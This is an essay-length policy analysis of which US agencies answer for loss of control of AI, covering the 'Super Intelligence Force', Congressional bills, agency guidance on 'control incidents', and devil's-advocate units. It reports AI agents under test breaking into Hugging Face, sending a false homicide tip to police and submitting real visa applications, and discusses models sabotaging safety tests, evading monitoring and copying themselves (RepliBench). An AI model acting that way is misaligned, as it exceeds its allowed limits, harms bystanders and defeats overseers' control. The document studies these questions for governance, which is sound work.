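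Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, helps defend hospitals, power grids and government computers. If an AI system broke into a hospital's network, CISA's staff could respond much as they would to an attack by a criminal gang, but they have no general duty to inspect the company that built the system. The intelligence director's office has a claim to responsibility mostly because Trump chose the current Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in October 2026 to coordinate the government's work on AI.

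The table compares the agencies' legal basis and resources. The CAISSI allocation comes from the Associated Press, the Pentagon contract from ExecutiveGov, and the proposed CISA budget from MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

| Organisation | Legal basis | Money and staff | Main AI concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No law of its own | $10 million a year; less than a third of the British institute's staff | Testing and standards |
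| Super Intelligence Office | Pentagon memorandum, 2021 | One order in July 2026 worth $821 million | Military superiority |
| NSA | Presidential memorandum, 1952 | Secret | Espionage and sabotage |
| Energy Department | Act of Congress, 1977 | About $50 billion a year for the whole department | Faster science; nuclear misuse |
| CISA | Act of Congress, 2018 | Senate proposal of about $2.68 billion for 2027; about 3,300 staff before losing roughly a third in 2025 | Attacks on infrastructure |
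| Intelligence director's office | Act of Congress, 2004 | Budget secret; just under 2,000 staff before cuts that began in 2025 | Foreign threats; coordination |

Misuse, espionage and falling behind a rival all fit these missions easily. Loss of control fits when it looks like something else, such as a cyberattack. We would expect this from Allison's and Halperin's arguments, although staff can do work that a mission statement leaves out. The budgets are also hard to compare. The Pentagon's order is worth about 80 times CAISSI's annual allocation, but it pays for data integration rather than safety research, and the work may last several years.

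### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. Clayton chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of these four leaders is from CAISSI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as members and Sacks as an outside participant.

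The charter requires the Force to review AI risks and how companies report breaches and hacks, and to recommend improvements under the government's existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Congress has given the Force no powers of its own.

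At their first official meeting, on 15 October, the leaders divided the work. Michael took reporting and response, Kupor critical infrastructure, and Ferguson law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and Cairncross are handling the voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed in September. Sacks is leading a study by the president's council of science advisers, and one of its three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That subject is the closest any of the work comes to loss of control, but the council is advisory and cannot give orders to agencies.

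Michael is designing the system that companies would use to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". The head of the Super Intelligence Office also reports to him, so part of his job is to get AI into military use. If a supplier told him that its model had evaded monitoring, he would have to weigh the warning against his own department's programmes. If a model secretly sabotaged its own safety tests, that would have to count as one of the "other issues", because the model would not have broken into anything.

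The Force's first case showed how many agencies a single incident can involve. During tests between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, MeriTalk reported. Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. The State Department ran the website, CAISSI could have tested the model, and the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has since announced an AI task force. Its founding memorandum is about misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memorandum does not obviously cover a system that acts against its developer's wishes.

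The creation of the Force is evidence that missions don't explain everything. It followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked another American company, Hugging Face, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. The hack was sudden and easy to trace, and officials responded even though no foreign state was behind it. But the president put his intelligence chief in charge of the response and gave the Force the aim of staying ahead of other countries.

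The Force has 120 days to report, so its report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period starts with the announcement, or 12 February if it starts with the adoption of the charter. Such a short-lived body is poorly suited to be responsible for a hazard that may take years to cause a disaster. This example assumes that a disaster is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years, and that investigators will certainly blame the Force if it happens within the 120 days. With the penalties from the earlier example, an official who worried only about that period would warn if the probability of danger was above about 76 percent. If the disaster were equally likely at any time in the next two years instead, the threshold would be about 24 percent. The Force's leaders also hold other posts, so investigators could still blame them after it ends.

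### Bills that would assign the task

Members of Congress disagree about which agency should take the lead. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

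The bill grew out of a June draft that would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The cause had to be a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or took harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Harmful autonomous action would include many cases of loss of control.

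Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would give the NSA up to 60 days to examine powerful models before release. MeriTalk reported that reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The list covers misuse but not loss of control. Members of Congress wrote it, not the NSA, but they may well have had the agency's existing work in mind.

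An earlier Senate bill is an exception to this pattern. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing of AI by the Energy Department. The department's staff would study loss of control, among other dangers. Congress can explicitly assign loss of control to an agency that has a security mission.

Congressional committees also guard their authority. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). After Democrats won both houses in the November elections, some incoming committee leaders tried to protect their jurisdictions by lobbying against a special AI panel, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By then, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER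 Act, partly to add audits of AI systems that help build new ones, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

None of these bills had become law by 1 December, and Trump opposes more regulation. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. If Wilson was right, this public interest should make agency heads more willing to take on the task, although some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity prices.

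### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science ministry, can't regulate companies either, but it has more influence than CAISSI. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models and credited CAISI with none. The institute also funds research on loss of control through the Alignment Project, which it launched in 2025 with more than £15 million for researchers, roughly twice CAISSI's annual allocation.

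Leung's two jobs bring the British institute about as close to the head of government as the White House plan would bring CAISSI. Closeness alone therefore needn't ruin a testing office. The institute still publishes its findings, so outsiders can notice if ministers interfere. British ministers may also find bad news easier to accept because most of the companies the institute tests are American.

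### One owner, a coordinator or several owners

The threshold model supports giving one agency responsibility for loss of control of AI, because the official's threshold for warning about a diffuse hazard fell from 78 percent to 26 percent when attribution was made certain.

Asteroids are a real example of a hazard with no enemy and a single responsible agency, NASA. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by then it had found fewer than half. Making one agency responsible prevented outright neglect of the search but didn't guarantee enough money for it.

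An agency with sole responsibility for a hazard can still neglect it if the agency's main mission is something else. In 2003 the US government moved FEMA, its disaster agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main purpose was to prevent terrorism. After the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress restored some of FEMA's functions and independence. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation.

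The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, because its mission is economic growth. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the testing centre to the Energy, State or Defense departments, according to Transformer. Halperin's argument suggests the Pentagon would be a risky place for it, because the people who run the Pentagon want to use AI.

A coordinator such as the Force can make agencies share information and settle disputes in an emergency. But it has no testers of its own, and its influence lasts only as long as the president's interest. Biosecurity shows what can happen without a strong lead agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* says that dozens of agencies share responsibility for it, and that the government usually waits for something to go wrong before deciding who should fix it. The paper argues for a single agency.

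Agencies with overlapping responsibilities can catch one another's mistakes, as the political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969. Suppose three agencies each have a 60 percent chance of noticing a dangerous fault in a model. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 94 percent chance that at least one will notice. But Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, warned in 2004 that people may work less hard when they expect others to catch a problem. If each agency's chance falls to 25 percent, the combined chance is only 58 percent, slightly lower than the 60 percent chance of a single agency making its full effort.

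The best protection against neglect is probably for Congress to make one agency responsible for loss of control by law, with the right to publish and no role in promoting or buying AI. A second team elsewhere could test some of the same models without seeing the first team's results, so that neither could rely on the other. The main objection is that the government may not find enough experts for two teams, given how much AI companies pay. Britain's institute already has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing, so it could do some of the second team's work, but only while American companies keep giving it access to their models.

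## How security agencies have treated AI misalignment

No law makes any American security agency responsible for misaligned AI, but security officials have still had to decide what to say and do about it. If fear of blame guides them, they are likely to talk mostly about the danger of falling behind China and to describe misalignment as a problem their agencies already handle, such as a cyberattack or misuse by criminals. They are also likely to act on misalignment only after it has done visible harm that people can trace to somebody.

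Officials' motives are best judged by whether they treated misalignment as a separate problem, and whether they did anything about it before the summer of 2026, when AI agents got into real computer systems without permission. Their statements about China are weak evidence, because someone who sincerely thought China was the greater danger would say the same.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

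On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent senior officials a memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

He may have meant alignment in the technical sense, as the opposite of misalignment. But he didn't define the word or use it anywhere else in the memorandum, and where he wrote "aligned" or "aligns", he meant in line with official policy. The sentence comes in a passage about adopting AI faster and measuring how quickly projects move, so he could instead have been telling staff not to wait until every office agreed.

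Hegseth's AI strategy weakens the checks that might catch a misaligned system. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If testers needed five weeks to find a serious fault, the system would already be in use. He also ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with power to waive any requirement that isn't set by law.

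Hegseth put the pressure on offices and named no penalty for individual staff who cause delays. An office that refuses the Pentagon AI chief's request for data must justify the refusal to Emil Michael, the technology chief, within seven days. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission. Budget officials will also review exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

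Three days later, Hegseth spoke more sharply at a SpaceX site in Texas. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". He didn't explain what a wartime approach to people would involve. But even a tester who doesn't expect to be fired might hesitate to delay a popular system. In the threshold model, even a small penalty for correct warnings could silence an official who was certain of a diffuse hazard.

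Each of the strategy's seven leading projects has a single accountable leader. In the threshold model, clearer attribution made officials more willing to warn about slow dangers. It could make these leaders less willing, because they report every month on speed. Their superiors will notice a delay within weeks, while a hidden fault in a model might not show for years.

The strategy also rules out models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) that this requirement could conflict with the safety limits companies commonly place on their models. Restrictions on use differ from safeguards against misalignment, but a company may use the same monitoring to enforce both.

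### A warning without an estimate

In the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, released in March by the intelligence director's office, ODNI (2026), analysts called it essential that humans keep control of "the machines" and of how people use AI. They also wanted engineers to reduce the risks of autonomous AI before militaries and intelligence services deployed it widely. The blame account does not predict that the agencies would express these concerns.

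Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she warned of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She was describing a danger that did not come from a foreign actor, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

But an official risks very little by giving such a general warning. The analysts gave no probability or date for a loss of control, so events can hardly prove them wrong. They were more specific about missiles in the same assessment, projecting that the number able to reach the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, a figure that events can prove wrong. The rest of the AI passage was mostly about the technology's uses, the advantages of American leadership and China's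 plan to take the lead by 2030.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that AI had a much larger place in the assessment than in the two previous years, but that neither the assessment nor the hearing gave meaningful attention to disinformation made with AI. In 2024, senior intelligence officials had warned the Senate about Russia's use of it. Fear of underrating a rival can't explain why that warning disappeared. The administration's preferences are a more likely reason, since it had spent the previous year dismantling government work against misinformation.

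### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the defence and intelligence agencies, replacing one that President Biden had issued in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Biden had already told the government's testing institute to check, with companies' cooperation, whether new models could carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models.

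The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires any AI the agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It does not use the terms "misalignment" or "loss of control", but the last two requirements address similar problems. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and a system that nobody can steer may well be misaligned. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. If nobody can steer or correct a system, people have lost control of it.

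Trump told the agencies to prioritise research on both qualities and gave them 120 days to produce standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks. He gave these orders before the Hugging Face break-in, and that timing counts against the prediction that officials would wait for visible harm.

However, the requirements apply only to AI that the agencies themselves use. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers to "fielded systems". The requirements would not cover a company testing an unreleased model on its own computers, which is where the trouble of the following months began.

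Much of the memorandum is about who controls an AI system rather than whether anyone can control it. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over the same question that spring.

Trump's definition of responding to an AI incident is also narrow. It covers lost or leaked data and "performance degradation", whether caused by a malfunction or an attack. It would barely cover an agent that was told to test one network's defences and broke into a neighbouring network as well, if the agent did so skilfully and no data was lost or leaked. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may deal with such cases.

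The public criticism came from outside the agencies. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the military's rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed. Warren was an opposition senator, and the president could not fire her.

### Agents outside their limits

In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted also came from a test. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one online and submitted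 that. The department processed none of the applications.

Nobody had told the models to do these things, but that doesn't prove they had hidden aims. The visa model seems to have carried on with its task in the wrong place. Still, the incidents were visible, and people could trace each one to a company. If the blame account is right, we would expect officials to have started acting at this point.

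On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that he called "morally binding". The companies agreed to set up internal controls and teams to track what their AI could do, work with outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, says that by early December they had also agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and for the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The same report says that Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape control.

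The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry. An official there confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the commission is a consumer protection agency and isn't expected to keep the country ahead of China.

Trump had also discussed AI with Xi Jinping. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Four days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews. An American official who takes part can point to the president's agreement if critics call the talks soft, but after that remark can't be sure how much the president would defend.

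### Clayton and the agencies

Jay Clayton, who had replaced Gabbard, set out his position before he took charge of the Super Intelligence Force. On 30 September he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that existing law could deal with the harm they did, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A few days later he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". His reason, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), was that falling behind would increase risks, "particularly from our adversaries", while leading would help the country address them.

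On 16 October, the day after the Force's first official meeting, Clayton talked on television about espionage and cyberattacks. He said that advanced AI "amplifies" existing threats to water, electricity and communications, and named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The Justice Department's new AI task force was also concerned with misuse. The blame account predicts these concerns.

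But on the same day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. They defined a new kind of event called a "super intelligence control incident". As Hoefer summarises it, an agent causes one when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so compromises the rules, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or keep people in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

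The agencies distinguished a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cyber incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Hidden instructions that a hacker uses to manipulate an agent don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The visa applications probably do count as a control incident, and so would a model's sabotage of its own safety tests if someone noticed it.

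This is strong evidence that security agencies can recognise misbehaviour by an AI system as a problem of its own. The definition is also more practical than "misalignment", because investigators can apply it without working out the model's goal. The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that stops short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They asked companies to report near-misses, preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. None of this is compulsory, and the agencies published it only after the summer's incidents.

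### Who answers for an AI agent

Clayton was blunter about companies' duties. He said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk. Under that standard, a company would be responsible even if it claimed that its agent had acted independently.

That rule makes harm from an AI agent easier to trace to a company. It may also protect officials, since it is an example of what Hood calls an agency strategy. If a model does serious damage, the public will look first at the company that built it, and may not ask why nobody in government had inspected the model. The rule also has an ordinary justification, which is that the developer knows the system best and is usually the only one able to fix it. But a company can't pay more than everything it owns, so the threat of liability deters the worst disasters least.

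The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to correct problems. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. Clayton soon said, however, they were considering mandatory reporting.

A reporting rule can discourage companies from looking for problems. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic noticed in late September that its model had sent the tip in July, and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of it came before the company knew. If officials punish late reports, companies have a reason to report what they find quickly, but also a reason not to look very hard. Hoefer adds that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when.

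Clayton has compared his approach to early aviation, when, he says, the government promoted flying and safety together. American aviation later moved away from that arrangement. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. In 1996, after a fatal crash in Florida, Congress removed the regulator's duty to promote the industry.

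### The British comparison

British officials raised loss of control earlier and more specifically. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, said in his annual public speech that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human oversight, and that MI5 needed to consider the risk. McCallum, a career intelligence officer, was speaking nine months before the Hugging Face break-in. He said he wasn't forecasting a Hollywood film, which suggests he saw some risk of ridicule.

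Britain's testing institute also shows that an agency's name can be a poor guide to its work. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Two months later its researchers published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself to other computers without permission, including obtaining computing power, stealing a copy of the model and surviving attempts to shut it down. The researchers found that the best models could do many of the separate tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves.

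The blame account can explain the difference between the two countries. Few people expect Britain to win the race to build the most powerful AI, so British officials have less to fear from seeming to lose it. But the difference could also arise because Britain has a smaller AI industry to protect and because its government set up its institute specifically to study these risks. The institute isn't a security agency, so McCallum's speech is the better comparison with the American agencies, but one speech is weak evidence.

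### Other reasons for the American record

American leaders may simply doubt that AI will escape control. Trump seems to, and he has kept saying so since the incidents. Emil Michael thinks the Pentagon has long used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. If he believes that, he has reason to support Hegseth's strategy even if he does not fear blame. Sincere doubt explains the October guidance less convincingly, because the staff who wrote it thought in detail about how an agent might evade control.

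Clayton may believe that leading is the safest course. Whether he is right depends partly on how careless the rival would be. Suppose that if the United States races, it has an 80 percent chance of staying ahead, and that its systems then have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. If it slows down, that risk falls to 4 percent, but its chance of staying ahead falls to 50 percent. If Chinese systems would have a 15 percent chance of escaping control whenever China led, the overall risk is 11 percent with racing and 9.5 percent with slowing down. If the Chinese figure is 25 percent, the overall risk is 13 percent with racing and 14.5 percent with slowing down. (These invented figures leave out what China might do deliberately with a lead.)

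An official who holds this belief should favour any safety measure that doesn't slow AI companies down. Incident reporting and the steerability research that Trump ordered both fit this expectation. The testing centre's small budget fits less well, because paying for more testers would hardly slow the companies.

The president's preferences explain the changes over time better than fear of missing a Chinese advance does. Officials could also have been blamed for underrating China when Biden was president, yet his memorandum gave more weight to caution, and less to speed, than Trump's did. The missing passage on disinformation also supports this explanation. If officials mainly fear displeasing the president, that fear could make them more cautious under a president who worried about misalignment.

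Industry influence probably affected the form of the response. A voluntary accord with auditors suits companies better than a licensing law. David Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, still advise Trump. But the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development, and the administration refused. AI companies in general also had no reason to welcome Hegseth's rule against limits on military use or Clayton's insistence on their liability.

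Lack of expertise may explain some of Clayton's language. He is a Wall Street lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, and he talks about AI in terms of disclosure, liability and enforcement. But lack of expertise can't explain the agencies' whole record, since their technical staff produced a careful definition of a control incident within two weeks of his appointment to lead the Force, and had probably been working on it for some time.

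These statements and documents are all public, and appointees made or approved most of them. They don't show whether a supervisor cut an analyst's longer passage on loss of control, or whether a Pentagon tester found a fault in a model and decided not to delay it. To learn that, researchers would need the drafts, test reports and personnel records, which agencies seldom release while the people involved still work there.

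## Devil's advocates and risk registers as remedies

An official who fears the consequences of giving an unwelcome warning may still give it if that is his job. Some agencies therefore make warnings safer to give by appointing a devil's advocate, a person or unit ordered to argue against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. Governments also keep risk registers, which list the main dangers to a country, score each one and make a department responsible for it. This should make it less likely that a danger is left with no one responsible for it.

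### How a devil's-advocate unit works

Israel's military intelligence service, Aman, set up the best-known devil's advocate unit in 1974, after the previous year's surprise attack. Its nickname, Ifcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true", according to Al Majalla.

*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how Aman's devil's advocate unit operated. Kuperwasser had run Aman's research division until 2006, so his own analysts wrote many of the papers the unit criticised. The unit had a standing task of writing papers that attacked the division's assessments, and did not have to wait for a request. Its memos went directly to the head of Aman and all the major decision-makers, so the analysts it criticised could not block them. Its members were experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and nobody could call them disloyal for disagreeing,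 because that was their job.

The unit also wrote papers about sudden changes for the worse, even when nobody in the defence establishment expected them. Kuperwasser mentions no similar duty to look for changes for the better, such as a sincere peace offer. A unit tasked with looking for changes for the worse guards against missed threats much better than against false alarms.

Aman also let any analyst write a "different opinion" memo criticising their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser says senior officers did not criticise analysts who wrote these memos, but analysts seldom did. He suggests this was because the official assessments already included their views. Analysts who feared for their promotion would also have avoided writing them.

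The unit's influence depended on the people it challenged. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 history of the unit, says the unit's criticism strained relations with the researchers, which could exclude it from discussions where it might have been useful. The historians found that the unit worked best when the head of Aman trusted its chief. They judge it by whether it makes analysts compete over the meaning of the evidence, not by whether its own assessments prove right. This standard is reasonable, but it makes a failing unit hard to recognise.

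### The warnings of September 2023

By October 2023 the unit had fewer officers, a lower-ranking commander and little relevance, according to *7 October* (Bar, 2024). *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) puts its staff at one civilian and a few reservists.

Its chief nevertheless warned four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he sent notes to military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He made the same argument at an annual intelligence meeting on 26 September and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. He thought Hamas felt threatened by progress towards normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia and by signs of recovery in the rival Palestinian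 Authority.

This account comes from a letter he wrote in December, when he had good reason to stress how clearly he had warned. But many people had received the notes and could have contradicted him. He also seems to have expected something smaller than the invasion by thousands of fighters that took place. Hanauer and Connell cite an Israeli television report whose headline quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts".

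Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have changed the result, because senior leaders were unwilling to be persuaded. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that civilian leaders' political priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. If so, a devil's advocate who speaks freely and reaches the right readers may still have no effect on decisions.

People outside the unit had much less protection. Soldiers watching the Gaza border reported men with maps examining the fence, and a senior commander threatened one of the soldiers with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense". According to the blame account, warning about an armed enemy, as she did, is usually safe, but it evidently isn't when superiors have already decided that the enemy wants quiet.

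### The Red Cell and Team B

The surprise of 1973 also led the director of the CIA, William Colby, to ask for an automatic challenge to agreed judgements. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, describes why the plan failed. Managers objected that someone playing a part would drift towards extreme positions, and that policymakers would not know what to do with an argument the agencies did not believe. Colby's staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. In February 1975 one of his deputies proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only for papers that were especially important or controversial, or where a mistake would be very damaging. Marchio found no record that Colby ever made a decision.

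Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" at the CIA to think unconventionally. Its memoranda were meant to provoke thought rather than give authoritative assessments. This protects the writers, who can't be blamed for forecasts they didn't make, but it also makes the memoranda easy to ignore. The group has examined the United States as well as its rivals. In a memorandum of February 2010, which WikiLeaks published, it asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the country as an exporter of terrorism. There is little public evidence about whether the Red Cell has made the agency's judgements more accurate.

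The most famous American exercise in organised challenge pushed towards a harder line. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a rival assessment of Soviet strategic weapons. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three "B Teams" then assessed Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives in competition with the agencies' own analysts. Marchio says the teams on air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity.

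Richard Pipes, a historian at Harvard, led the team on Soviet objectives. The team acknowledged in its report that its members were known for taking a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and accused the agencies of judging Soviet aims by American standards. They found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that it might have done so anyway. They expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as it turned out to have. Somebody soon leaked the report, and opponents of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, used it in their campaign.

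Pipes had some grounds for suspicion, because the agencies had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. But a team of hawks could only test whether the estimates were too mild. A fair exercise would also have had a team testing whether they were too alarming. In 1986, CIA analysts showed that such a challenge is possible, when they argued that an Iranian victory over Iraq might make Tehran more moderate and reduce the threat to American interests.

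### Assigned and sincere dissent

Readers have good reason to discount objections from a devil's advocate unit that objects to every assessment. If a danger has a 5 percent chance of being real, a reader who learns only that the unit has objected should still put the chance at 5 percent. The unit can change the reader's mind only through the quality of its arguments. An objection from an analyst who speaks up voluntarily is more informative. If he would object in 60 percent of cases where the danger is real and 10 percent of cases where it isn't, his objection should raise the reader's estimate to 24 percent.

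Sincere dissent also seems to make people think harder. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was told to play devil's advocate. The groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions, even when the others knew that the devil's advocate really held the view he was arguing for. The role itself therefore seems to have weakened the effect. In a companion study, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of new arguments for what they already believed.

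Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar result in a German experiment with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three and chose which articles to read before making a decision. Groups whose members really disagreed were less likely to read only what supported their preference. Assigning a devil's advocate also reduced this bias, but not as much.

An assigned critic still appears to be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought agreement, although their members were less satisfied and less keen to work together again. The participants had no security careers to protect. In an agency where sincere dissenters keep quiet, a devil's advocate may be the only available source of dissent.

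The structured techniques that agencies teach their analysts include listing several hypotheses and checking each piece of evidence against all of them. A RAND Corporation review quoted by Hanauer and Connell found that intelligence reports using the techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes, though that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned the hypothesis-checking method with colleagues who had not, and the untrained group was slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaging across analysts, helped much more, cutting the average error by 61 percent.

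Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) point out that most of these techniques correct an error in only one direction. For example, a method that makes analysts less confident will improve the work of overconfident analysts but harm the work of underconfident ones. Team B, too, could correct an error in only one direction.

### How a risk register scores a danger

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers all types of hazard and rates floods, terrorist attacks and pandemics on the same scales. The 2026 register has 95 entries (UK government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). Departments or other public bodies own the risks and estimate their likelihood and impact, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the 2023 edition.

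To score a future pandemic, the health department first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event. In the 2026 edition, an unknown pathogen causes illness in up to half the population, or about 35 million people.

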